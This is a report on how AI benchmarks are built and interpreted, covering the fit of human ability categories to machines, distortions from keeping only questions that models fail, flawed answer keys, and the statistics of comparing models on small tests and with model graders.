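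### Whether human categories fit machines

The main objection to the psychological batteries is that theories of human ability describe how people differ from one another, and machines may differ in other ways. Someone who can explain the aims of the Congress of Vienna can normally also remember what a friend told them yesterday. GPT-5 could do only the first. Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities go together in known ways, and testers can't assume the same of a machine. (Factor analysis of many models' scores can check which of their abilities do go together.)

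Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They note that fluid reasoning strongly predicts how people do on other cognitive tests but may not do so for AI, which is partly why they give it no extra weight. They defend using human categories because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Since they define AGI as matching a person, a list of what people can do is a sensible checklist. But this doesn't justify using a system's total of 57 to predict how it would do at a job nobody has tested.

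Burnell and colleagues expect that some human abilities will turn out to be irrelevant to machines and that machines will develop abilities missing from their list. The framework includes "text perception" as a separate ability with no exact human equivalent, because language models receive text directly, whereas people read with their eyes or fingers. They call the list a starting point and say that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

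Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the concept of intelligence. They argue that researchers have never agreed on what it is, and they show that models with higher ARC-AGI scores don't always do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. They propose measuring generality instead, as average performance over a broad distribution of tasks, together with how steadily success falls as tasks get harder. This avoids the dispute about human categories, but a model's average depends on which distribution is chosen, just as GPT-5's total depends on the weights. Raji and colleagues' complaint about GLUE, that nobody had defined the population of tasks it was supposed to represent, applies here too.

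### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

These disagreements had practical consequences when GPT-6 Astra came out. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman, who had declared that AGI had arrived, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. According to Information Age, he also boasted about Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

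AGI Society responded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" and compared Astra with many of the tests proposed since Turing's imitation game. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage designed one of these tests with ten very different tasks, and would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Astra's published results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra had no direct results on several of the proposed tests.

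A score on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery would at least have shown which abilities were still missing, but as of August 2026 their website listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The battery shows how much the two sides disagree about the evidence. It links ARC-AGI-3 to adaptation, the ability to notice when an unstated rule has changed and find the new one. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, and full marks would have raised its total from 57 to 58.

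## Does choosing questions that models fail distort the comparison?

Many benchmark makers keep the questions that a panel of models fails. A model can fail a question because it lacks a skill, because the answer key is wrong, or by chance. Selecting for failure keeps all three kinds of question, and each kind affects the comparison between models differently.

### Unlucky answers

Suppose models A and B each have a 50% chance of solving any one of 1,000 questions. A benchmark maker runs A once and keeps the 500 or so questions it fails. On its recorded answers, A scores 0% on the new benchmark, while B scores about 50%, although the two models are equally good. If the maker runs A again on the same 500 questions, A also scores about 50%. The whole gap comes from using the same answers to choose the questions and to score the model.

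Real models are more consistent than this. Suppose A always solves 200 of the questions, never solves another 200, and has a 50% chance on each of the remaining 600. The filter keeps the 200 that A never solves and about 300 of the uncertain ones. On a second run, A solves about 150 of these 500, or 30%. It recovers 30 of the 50 points it lost, and the other 20 come from questions it can't do. If B finds the same questions hard, it also scores 30% and the comparison is fair. If B is just as good overall but its weak spots are unrelated to A's, it scores about 50% and appears much better.

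### Wrong answer keys

If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so a filter that selects questions models fail will keep that question. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate questions (3%) have wrong keys, and the models fail 20% of the other 970. The filter keeps 194 sound questions and all 30 bad ones, so 13% of the benchmark has wrong keys. This share is higher when the models are better, because they fail fewer of the sound questions.

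| Sound questions that the models fail | Questions kept | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 806 | 4% |
| 20% | 224 | 13% |
| 5% | about 79 | 38% |

So the same pool of candidates gives a worse benchmark each time models improve, unless people check the keys more carefully.

If 13% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model would score 87%, and a 10-point gap between two models on the correctly keyed questions would shrink to about 9 points. The models' ranking usually stays the same, but it can change when two models have close scores and one of them tends to make the same mistakes as the question writers.

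*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives a small real example. After several models had answered 73 multiple-choice statistics questions from three exams, its authors reviewed every question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. The other questions they reviewed were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models could not see. A failure filter would have kept them all. (Since the authors reviewed only these questions, they could have missed wrong keys elsewhere.)

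### Lost skills

Keeping only the questions that one model fails can reverse the ranking of two models, even when every answer key is correct and nobody reuses old answers. Suppose a benchmark maker starts with 500 arithmetic questions and 500 spatial reasoning questions and keeps the ones that model A fails.

| | Arithmetic | Spatial reasoning | All 1,000 questions | Filtered set, fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
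| Model A | 90% | 30% | 60% | 38% |
| Model B | 60% | 50% | 55% | 51% |

A fails 50 arithmetic questions and 350 spatial ones. Spatial reasoning was half of the original pool and is now seven eighths of the test, so B leads. The result is fair for a test of spatial reasoning but misleading if the maker still calls it a test of reasoning in general. A doesn't have to be on the panel for this to happen, because any model with the same strengths would have produced a similar set of questions.

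Bowman and Dahl pointed out in 2021 that such a benchmark rewards developers when their new model makes different errors from the panel's models, even if it doesn't make fewer. B, for example, makes more errors than A on the full pool but ranks higher on the selected questions. They suggest that a developer could exploit this by avoiding the data used to train the panel's models, so that the new model makes different mistakes.

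The choice of tasks can change a ranking even without a new filter. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) re-ranked 55 models using subsets of the eight language tasks in SuperGLUE. The 70 possible sets of four tasks put six different models in first place, and almost 60 of the 70 disagreed about the top three. Most of the models were variants of one design, so their scores were probably close together and easy to reorder. Even so, the result shows that a ranking can depend heavily on which half of a benchmark is used.

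### Early experiments with filtering

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues ran the first large test of how filtering affects model rankings. They filtered four language datasets with each of 18 models separately. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the questions, removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process until each round removed few questions. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

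Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing gives about 33%. The models' ranking also changed from one filter to the next. Phang and colleagues note that some of this may be noise, because a handful of answers can move a model several places when all the scores are between 35% and 45%.

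The pattern was clearer when the filter and the tested model shared a base model. The tested model then usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Phang and colleagues had trained the tested copies separately from the filtering copies, so an unlucky set of answers can't explain the drop. Models with the same base evidently share weaknesses, and the filter had selected questions that expose them.

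The filters also tended to keep questions on which people disagreed. In two of the datasets, five crowdworkers had labelled each question, and the stronger the filter, the less they agreed about the questions that remained. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled.

### The penalty for being on the panel

Benchmark makers now usually filter questions with several models. BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of 148 programming tasks from the 1,140 in BigCodeBench, keeps tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solve, among other criteria. Li proved in November 2026 that a model's own vote can never raise its score under rules like this.

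If a panel of four models keeps only questions that fewer than two of them solve, one member's answer, say model A's, affects the selection only when exactly one of the other three solves the question. If none of them does, the question stays whatever A does, and if two or three do, it is removed either way. When exactly one does, the question stays if A fails and is removed if A succeeds. A's answer can therefore only keep questions A got wrong or remove questions A got right. The same argument works for any panel size and threshold, as long as the benchmark's maker scores A on the same answers used to select the questions.

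To see how large the effect can be, suppose 40 questions stay whether or not A solves them, and A solves 10. Another 20 stay only if A fails them, and A solves 8. The 12 it fails stay, so A scores 10 out of 52, or 19%. If an outside model that also solves 8 of the 20 replaces A on the panel, the 12 questions that model fails stay instead. A may well solve 5 of those and score 15 out of 52, or 29%.

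Li measured the penalty by drawing thousands of combinations of models and panels from archived results. He compared a model's score when an outside model replaced it on the panel with its score when the outside model replaced another member. The table gives the average penalty in percentage points. Ranges come from figures that Li reported as penalty times panel size, divided here by panel size.

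| Models on the panel | BigCodeBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.1–9.4 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| 32 | 1.0–1.2 | 2.1 |
| 64 | 0.5–0.6 | 1.0 |
| 96 | 0.4 | not tested |

Doubling the panel roughly halves the penalty on BigCodeBench, but the penalty falls more slowly on MMLU. Few benchmark makers use more than about ten models, so a panel member can easily lose several points, which is more than the usual gap between leading models.

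Some of the penalty remains when the model answers again. BigCodeBench gives each task in two formats, a detailed description and a short instruction. Li had panels of eight models vote with their answers to the detailed descriptions, then scored the models on the short instructions. The penalty fell from 4.05 points to 1.24, and across panel sizes about a third of it remained. This is the closest Li's data comes to a rerun, though changing the format may remove more of the penalty than repeating the same prompts would. The result suggests that most of the penalty comes from failures that don't repeat, and the rest from persistent weaknesses.

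Choosing questions this way also lowers the scores of models related to the panel members. Li compared panels that had four of their eight members from one model line, such as Qwen, with panels that had only one. Models from that line that had never voted scored 0.66 points lower on the questions the concentrated panels kept, relative to similar models from other lines. The effect is small, but Li detected it for six of the seven lines he tested. A larger panel doesn't necessarily help, since a random panel of 64 also contains more relatives of each model. On MMLU, panel members from the same line added between 0.25 and 1.26 points to a model's penalty, and this part did not shrink as the penalty for the model's own vote did.

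### Does the ranking change?

A penalty of a point or two changes a ranking only if the models' scores are close. Li looked for such changes in MMLU-Pro, which excludes the MMLU questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Four of the eight were Llama-2 models. After this filter and a later review, 6,580 of MMLU's 14,042 questions remained.

Five of the eight panel models have archived MMLU answers. On the remaining questions, they lost 1.68 points more than unrelated models of similar overall accuracy. Llama-2-13b lost 5.4 points more and Llama-2-7b lost 2.0 points more, while Yi-6B did about a point better than its comparison group.

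Li then compared every pair among these five models and 70 others that do not descend from the panel. On the remaining questions, 261 of the 2,775 pairs reversed their order from the full set, whereas random sets of the same size reversed only 16 to 39. Most of these reversals involved models that were close to guessing. Of the 70 outside models, 31 scored between 24% and 27% on the remaining questions, where guessing gives 25%, so their order means little. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, compared with 1 to 8 in random sets. Li chose the 30% cutoff after seeing the results, which makes this last comparison a little less convincing.

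None of the 261 reversals met Li's standard for an established reversal. That standard requires clear differences in both directions after allowing for the large number of pairs. When he added 79 descendants of the panel models, 36 reversals met it, and in all 36 the model that fell behind descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. The greater difficulty of the remaining questions doesn't explain this pattern. Of 770 pairs of a Llama-2-7b descendant and an unrelated model, 315 changed order, compared with 34 to 44 for sets that matched the remaining questions in subject, estimated difficulty and answer key. Li could not rule out that the later review contributed.

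On BigCodeBench-Hard he found no established reversals. It ordered 935 of 11,628 pairs of models (about 8%) differently from the full benchmark, but random sets of the same size, 148 tasks, reorder between 615 and 975 pairs, so a test this small can reorder that many even when its tasks aren't chosen for difficulty.

For models that are unrelated to the panel and score clearly above guessing, there is little evidence that filtering changes the ranking more than removing questions at random would. For models related to the panel, filtering can change the ranking considerably. Li's evidence is limited because he ran each model only once per format, tested the penalty on only two benchmarks, and drew his panels at random, whereas benchmark makers choose theirs.

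### Questions that favour one family

The pattern that puts relatives at a disadvantage is what psychologists call differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF when people or models of equal ability, but from different groups, have different chances of answering it correctly. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes DIF as the standard framework for testing whether an item measures the same construct at the same difficulty in different groups.

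For example, suppose that among models scoring 60% on a benchmark, 80% of the Llama models solve a certain question but only 40% of the Qwen models do. In the two-parameter IRT formula, with a discrimination of 1 and an ability of 0, the question has a difficulty of −1.4 for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. If Llama models did better on the question only because they were better overall, there would be no DIF. DIF doesn't prove that a question is unfair, because the question may require a real skill that one family has and the other lacks.

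Differential item functioning (DIF) seems to be common in AI benchmarks. Li describes work by Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), who matched models descended from Llama and Qwen by total score. In five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the questions showed large DIF. On two benchmarks where the families nearly tied, the researchers could give either one a lead of six to eleven points by choosing questions with features that predicted which family would do better.

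Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested how this affects individual comparisons. They split thousands of models in half by owner, the person or organisation that released them. They used one half to find the items with the least DIF among five families, then ranked models from the other half on only those items. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random sets of items with the same length and mix of subjects and difficulty. The table covers pairs of models from different families whose full scores were within one percentage point.

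| Benchmark | Pairs reversed, low-DIF items | Pairs reversed, random items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On the first four benchmarks, a lead of less than a point depends heavily on which questions the test includes. Larger leads are much more reliable, since only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families changed order.

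It's harder to say why the near-ties are so fragile. No family gained on every benchmark. On the first four benchmarks, close pairs within the same family also reversed about 10 points more often than expected from random sets, so family differences explain only part of the effect. Zheng and Yang had two language models label the content of high-DIF and ordinary questions, but neither topic nor question type reliably explained the difference. The effects were smaller when they adjusted for ability in another way, and they do not claim that the low-DIF questions make a better test.

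A failure filter will tend to pick up items with DIF against the model families on its panel, as MMLU-Pro's probably did with Llama-2. Benchmark makers who look for questions on which models trail people are deliberately selecting for DIF between people and models. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* uses DIF to search a chemistry test and a university entrance exam for items on which students and six chatbots diverge, which subject experts then examine. Such items are useful for finding weaknesses, but average scores on them can't show how models compare with people on chemistry as a whole.

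### Audits of answer keys

Selecting only questions that models fail should also collect questions whose official answers are wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a good place to look for these errors, because contributors could submit only questions that leading models had failed. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used such an agent and independent experts to check the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, then ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

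Physics has similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 questions found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One was about how long a material will last under repeated stress, and the answer depends on the maximum number of cycles assumed. The answer key uses 10⁷, but 10⁶ is an equally standard choice, so a model that uses 10⁶ is marked wrong despite sound reasoning.

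A fairly small error rate among contributors could explain all this. If 3% of the roughly 70,000 attempted questions had wrong answers and all of those passed the filter, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that the models failed, or 16%. Human review should then have lowered that share, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* says the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

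In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 as they stood, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Not all of the roughly three quarters that were revised or left uncertain had wrong answers, because some revisions fixed notation or the worked solution, and an uncertain answer may be right. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong.

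Some of that gain may come from how the questions were corrected. Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, a developer of AI models, used several models' answers to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs. This could bias the corrected keys toward the answers models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions. Zhai and colleagues also found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the problem or the key. Some of the overconfidence that the exam's makers reported may therefore have come from models that were confident and right but marked wrong.

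Coding benchmarks use tests instead of an answer key to check a model's program. SWE-bench Verified consists of the 500 real software problems that remained after people reviewed 1,699 from the larger SWE-bench. Li ranked 24 systems on the 500 problems and again on all 1,699. Only 2 of the 276 pairs of systems changed places, compared with up to 6 for random sets of 500 problems. The review had little effect on the ranking, although it changed the scores and the gaps between systems. Reviewers can also miss faulty tests, which would continue to reject correct programs from every system.

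Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use statistical patterns in models' answers to flag questions for experts to review. A benchmark maker should run this kind of check before filtering, because if every panel model fails a question, their answers contain no pattern to analyse.

### What helps

The cheapest remedy is to run the panel's models again before publishing their scores, which removes the effect of unlucky answers. In Li's test with two prompt formats, about two thirds of the penalty disappeared. A benchmark maker can also run each model several times before filtering and keep only the questions it fails every time. A model that solves a question half the time has only a 1 in 16 chance of failing it in all four of four runs. But rerunning the models does not correct wrong answer keys or restore arithmetic questions that the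 filter has removed.

Using some models to select the questions and comparing others ensures that no compared model is penalized for helping to select questions it failed. Zheng and Yang do this by dividing models by owner, but two owners can release versions of the same base model, so dividing by family would be safer. Models released after the benchmark can't have helped select its questions, though many are successors of models that did. And in the example with arithmetic and spatial reasoning, A would fall behind even if an unrelated model with similar strengths had selected the questions.

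An unfiltered control set is better at revealing lost skills. The maker draws some questions at random from the candidates before filtering, checks their answer keys, and gives them to every model. Suppose the control set in the same example has 200 questions. A leads B on it by 5 points, with a margin of about ±10, which is too wide to show which model is better. But A trails by 14 points on the filtered set. If the two sets are separate samples, the 19-point shift has a margin of about ±12, so even this small control set can show that the filter changed the comparison.

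Bowman and Dahl instead propose supplementing an ordinary benchmark with occasional competitions in which people try to write valid questions that defeat each of several systems. The competitions measure how hard each system is to defeat, so no single model's failures determine which questions the others get.

Disclosing how questions were filtered doesn't correct the distortion, but it helps readers see which comparisons to distrust. Li recommends that benchmark makers name the panel's models and their families, state the exact filtering rule, keep every model's answer to every question, and report results separately for panel models and other models from the same families. Li could trace the Llama-2 models' losses on MMLU-Pro because he knew which eight models had voted. But he didn't have their votes, so he could not tell how many of the missing questions had been removed by the filter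 and how many by reviewers.

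## How many questions does a comparison of two models need?

Suppose one model answers 21 of 30 questions correctly and another answers 23. The second may be better, or it may have been lucky with two questions. The number of questions needed to tell depends mostly on how large the real gap is and how often one model answers correctly when the other doesn't. Detecting the small gaps between leading models usually takes hundreds or thousands of questions.

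### Error bars for a few dozen questions

An exact calculation shows that a model with 30 of 30 correct could still have a true failure rate of almost 10%, at 95% confidence, although the usual formula gives it a margin of error of zero. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of getting all 30 right is (1 − f)³⁰, which is 5% when f is 9.5%. It would take about 300 correct answers in a row to bring this upper limit down to 1%.

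Statisticians have two common replacements for the usual interval. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval leaves out only those accuracies that would make a score this high, or this low, very unlikely. The Wilson interval still uses a bell curve, but calculates the standard error from each possible true accuracy instead of from the observed score. For a score p on n items, with z = 1.96, its limits are

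(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Correct out of 30 | Usual interval | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 54% to 86% | 52% to 83% | 51% to 85% |
| 29 | 90% to 103% | 83% to 99% | 83% to 100% |
| 30 | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% | 88% to 100% |

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated 80,000 sets of benchmark results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items each. They knew the true accuracy behind each set, so they could count how often an interval contained it. With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals missed the true accuracy 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Bootstrap intervals, which come from redrawing the same items thousands of times, were also too narrow. For example, if a model answers all 30 items correctly, every redraw is also a perfect score, so the interval has zero width.

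Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts with every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely and updates on the results. After 30 correct answers out of 30, its interval runs from 89% to 99.9%. Their main simulations also drew the true accuracies evenly from that full range, which suits the Bayesian method, but it generally did at least as well as the usual intervals when they drew the accuracies differently. They found the exact interval wider than necessary.

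*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports further simulations for tests with 15 to 100 items and also recommends Wilson intervals for single scores. Its software package, evalstats, picks a suitable method automatically and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### Detecting a gap between 70% and 75%

Suppose two models would score 70% and 75% on an unlimited supply of similar questions. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (a power of 80%), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the models are equally good. The number of items needed is approximately

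n = 7.85 × V / d²

where d is the real difference and V is the variance that each item adds to the comparison. The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power.

If each model answers its own set of questions, V is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.3975, and each model needs about 1,250 items. If both answer the same questions, V is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right, minus d². With disagreement on 15% of the questions, V is 0.1475 and about 460 items are enough. On those 460, the better model would typically be the only one right on 46 and the weaker model on 23. (A slightly different formula by Connor, which *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) uses to plan comparisons between an old and a new model, gives 469.)

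Testing both models on the same questions helps because a question that both get right, or both get wrong, doesn't affect the difference between them. The benefit depends on the models making similar mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on 40% of the questions, and the comparison would need 1,250 shared questions, as many as with separate sets.

| Real scores | Items per model, separate sets | Shared items, 15% disagreement |
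|---|---|---|
| 70% and 71% | 32,600 | 11,800 |
| 70% and 72% | 8,100 | 2,900 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 | 460 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 | 110 |

A small test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that two models are equally good. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes this point about comparisons with 200 questions. If the models disagree on 15% of the questions, the gap between them must be about 7.5 points or more for a test of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

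Showing that two models are nearly equal takes many more items. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) includes a plan for testing whether a compressed model stays within 2 points of the original. If the two models disagree on 15% of items, the standard formula for such a test requires about 3,200 items, even if they are equally accurate.

### The exact paired test

These formulas also rely on the bell curve, so they are unreliable for very small tests. McNemar's exact test does not use the bell curve, and it counts only the questions on which the models disagree. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. With five disagreements that all favour model A, the chance of a split this uneven, in either direction, is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. With six it is 0.031. A result below the customary 0.05 therefore requires at least six disagreements,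 and if there are exactly six, they must all favour the same model.

| Disagreements | Least one-sided split with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 5 | none |
| 6 | 6 to 0 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 |
| 30 | 21 to 9 |

Suppose model A answers 25 of 30 questions correctly and model B answers 20, all of which A also gets right. A leads by 17 percentage points, but the models disagree on only five questions, so the difference isn't significant. Two models that disagree on 15% of questions will disagree on only four or five in a 30-question test, which is usually too few for any result to be significant.

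*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has about 26 questions per language. For two systems that disagree on 25% of the questions, its approximate formula gives 34 points as the smallest gap it could reliably detect at its stricter 1% threshold. But such systems can't be more than 25 points apart, so no gap between them would be large enough to detect reliably. *PolyRoute* doesn't rank systems within a single language.

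Some other small benchmarks publish their limits. *SudoBench* (2026), which has 45 scenarios, lists the smallest statistically significant split for each plausible number of disagreements between two models. *Qistas* (2026), a fairness test that uses paired cases, labels any group with fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample". Its refusal test uses 50 pairs instead of the original 30 because a calculation showed that 30 would reveal only flagrant bias.

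The exact test is a little too strict, because its p-values jump from one possible split to the next. Arawjo recommends the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the split that occurred. With this version, five disagreements in the same direction are significant (p = 0.031). A tester should choose between the two versions before seeing the results.

To estimate the size of the difference, Arawjo prefers the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction before applying the usual formula. In the simulations, it had better worst-case performance than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for paired comparisons.

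Comparing more than two candidates increases the risk of error. Arawjo gave a small language model eight prompts for sorting 120 customer-support tickets and drew random sets of 20 tickets. In 43% of these sets, the prompt with the best score wasn't the best overall. The recommended methods, corrected for 28 comparisons, ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of the 20-ticket sets, but in 97% of sets of 80 tickets.

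### The top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard

SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems, many more than these tests. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) applied the exact paired test to each pair of neighbours among the top thirty entries on the benchmark's leaderboard and found no significant differences. The smallest of the 29 p-values was 0.545.

The scores are close together. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) lists the top six entries as solving 396, 396, 394, 388, 387 and 384 problems. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that all thirty scores fall within 8.8 points, so neighbouring scores differ by an average of 0.3 points, or one or two problems. Suppose two entries disagree on 68 problems, and the leader solves 37 of them while the other solves 31. The p-value for this six-problem lead is about 0.54. For the difference to be significant, the leader would need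 to solve 43 of the 68 and the other 25, a lead of 3.6 points.

Entries whose scores are further apart are easier to separate. Of the 435 pairs among the top thirty, 194 differ significantly when each pair is tested alone. If all thirty were equally good, chance would produce about 22 such results. After a strict correction for the number of comparisons, 41 pairs still differ significantly. The leaderboard can therefore support some claims that one entry is better than another well below it, but not the claim that the first entry is better than the second.

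Dropping the problems that don't separate the best systems doesn't make it easier to tell those systems apart. *Coding Agents Have Converged* rescored the entries on the 209 problems that some but not all of the top twenty solved. The scores spread out, and three pairs of neighbours in the ranking swapped places. The differences between neighbours were still not significant, because problems on which two systems agree don't affect the paired test.

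Even a smaller test can distinguish models ranked next to each other if their real abilities differ more. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* found significant differences within three of nine such pairs on its own 280-item coding benchmark.

### How repeatable is a ranking?

A paired test compares two models, while a reliability coefficient describes how repeatable the differences are across a whole group. One way to estimate reliability from a single round of testing is to check internal consistency, meaning whether models that do well on some items also tend to do well on the others. For items marked right or wrong, the usual measure is the Kuder-Richardson formula, KR-20:

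KR-20 = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of the total scores)

Here n is the number of items and p is the share of models that solve a given item. If the items were uncorrelated, the variance of the models' total scores would equal the sum of p(1 − p) over all items, and KR-20 would be zero.

Suppose half of the models solve each item of Plan-40, the invented planning test. The sum is then 40 × 0.25 = 10. If the variance of the models' total scores is 24, KR-20 is 0.60. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how this would change if the test were k times as long, with more items of the same kind:

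new reliability = k × old / (1 + (k − 1) × old)

By the Spearman-Brown formula, tripling Plan-40 to 120 items would raise its reliability from 0.60 to 3 × 0.60 / (1 + 2 × 0.60), or about 0.82. Reaching 0.95 would take more than 500 items.

Reliability also falls when the models are more alike. If the variance of the total scores on the original 40 items were 12 instead of 24, KR-20 would be 0.17 instead of 0.60.

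On SWE-bench Verified, reliability also falls as the comparison narrows to the top entries. *Coding Agents Have Converged* reports a KR-20 of 0.994 for all 134 entries, 0.940 for the top fifty, 0.722 for the top twenty and 0.475 for the top ten. By the Spearman-Brown formula, ranking the top ten with a reliability of 0.90 would take about 5,000 problems. A reliability of 0.99 for a very mixed group of models is therefore little evidence that a benchmark can rank the best ones, which is the comparison most readers care about.

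Internal consistency doesn't show whether a model would give the same answers again or whether another prompt would change them. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, recommend running each case several times and warn that a prompt's wording can affect performance. A tester who tries several wordings and runs each one several times can split the variance of a score into parts that come from the questions, the wording and the runs.

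In an invented example, a model scores 70%. Differences between questions contribute 0.14 to the variance per question, and run-to-run changes contribute 0.07. Changing the wording shifts the model's score on the whole test, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Test | Share of variance from questions | From wording | From runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 items, one wording | 63% | 5% | 32% | 8.6 points |
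| 1,000 items, one wording | 23% | 66% | 11% | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 items, five wordings | 60% | 34% | 6% | 1.5 points |

With 30 items, the choice of questions is the largest source of error, so the tester should write more of them. With 1,000 items, the largest source is the wording, and adding questions with the same wording wouldn't reduce that error. When two models are compared, the effect of wording cancels out only if it helps both equally.

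### Agreement between graders

Open-ended answers add another source of error because graders can disagree. The simplest check is how often two graders give the same mark, but this can be misleading when most answers pass. If two graders each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible agreement beyond chance. If the two graders instead agree on 91% of answers, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For numerical scores, McKinney and colleagues recommend measures such as the intraclass correlation, which also falls when one grader consistently gives higher marks.

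A tester with a fixed budget must choose between more questions and more graders per question. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports on simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, based on five datasets about toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness. Many questions with a few graders each work best when the score is agreement with the majority of graders. Matching the whole spread of opinion takes fewer questions but usually more than ten graders for each, compared with the standard three to five. About 1,000 ratings in total were often enough if testers divided them well between questions and graders.

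Many developers use language models as graders because they are cheap. High agreement with people doesn't make their scores safe to compare, as Arawjo shows with 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained human raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.47). Six language models graded the same essays, and on a sample of 30 essays per topic, their agreement with the human raters was what is conventionally called "substantial" (kappa = 0.66). Yet the models' average scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002).

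The models had mainly overrated the essays on one topic, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Kappa was high because most individual marks were close to the human ones, but small errors in the same direction create a false difference between groups. Grading more essays the same way would only make the false result look more certain.

Arawjo proposes having people grade a random sample of the answers and using their grades to correct the model's. Suppose a model grader passes 78% of A's answers and 72% of B's. On the sample, its pass rate is 8 points higher than the human graders' for A and 1 point higher for B. Subtracting these differences gives corrected scores of 70% for A and 71% for B, so A no longer leads. The method, called prediction-powered inference, also widens the margins of error to allow for the small size of the human sample.

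After this correction, the difference between the essay topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different samples of human grades, the difference was significant in 5% of the corrected tests, about the intended rate of false alarms.

A model grader saves less human work than it seems to. If its scores share 40% of their variance with human scores, 30 human grades combined with model grades for 300 answers are about as informative as 47 human grades alone. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades for each model or condition.

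### Questions that share a source

Questions that share a source aren't independent, so a hundred versions of the same few problems contain much less information than their number suggests. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items from each source, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on items from the same source. Dividing the total number of items by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent items.

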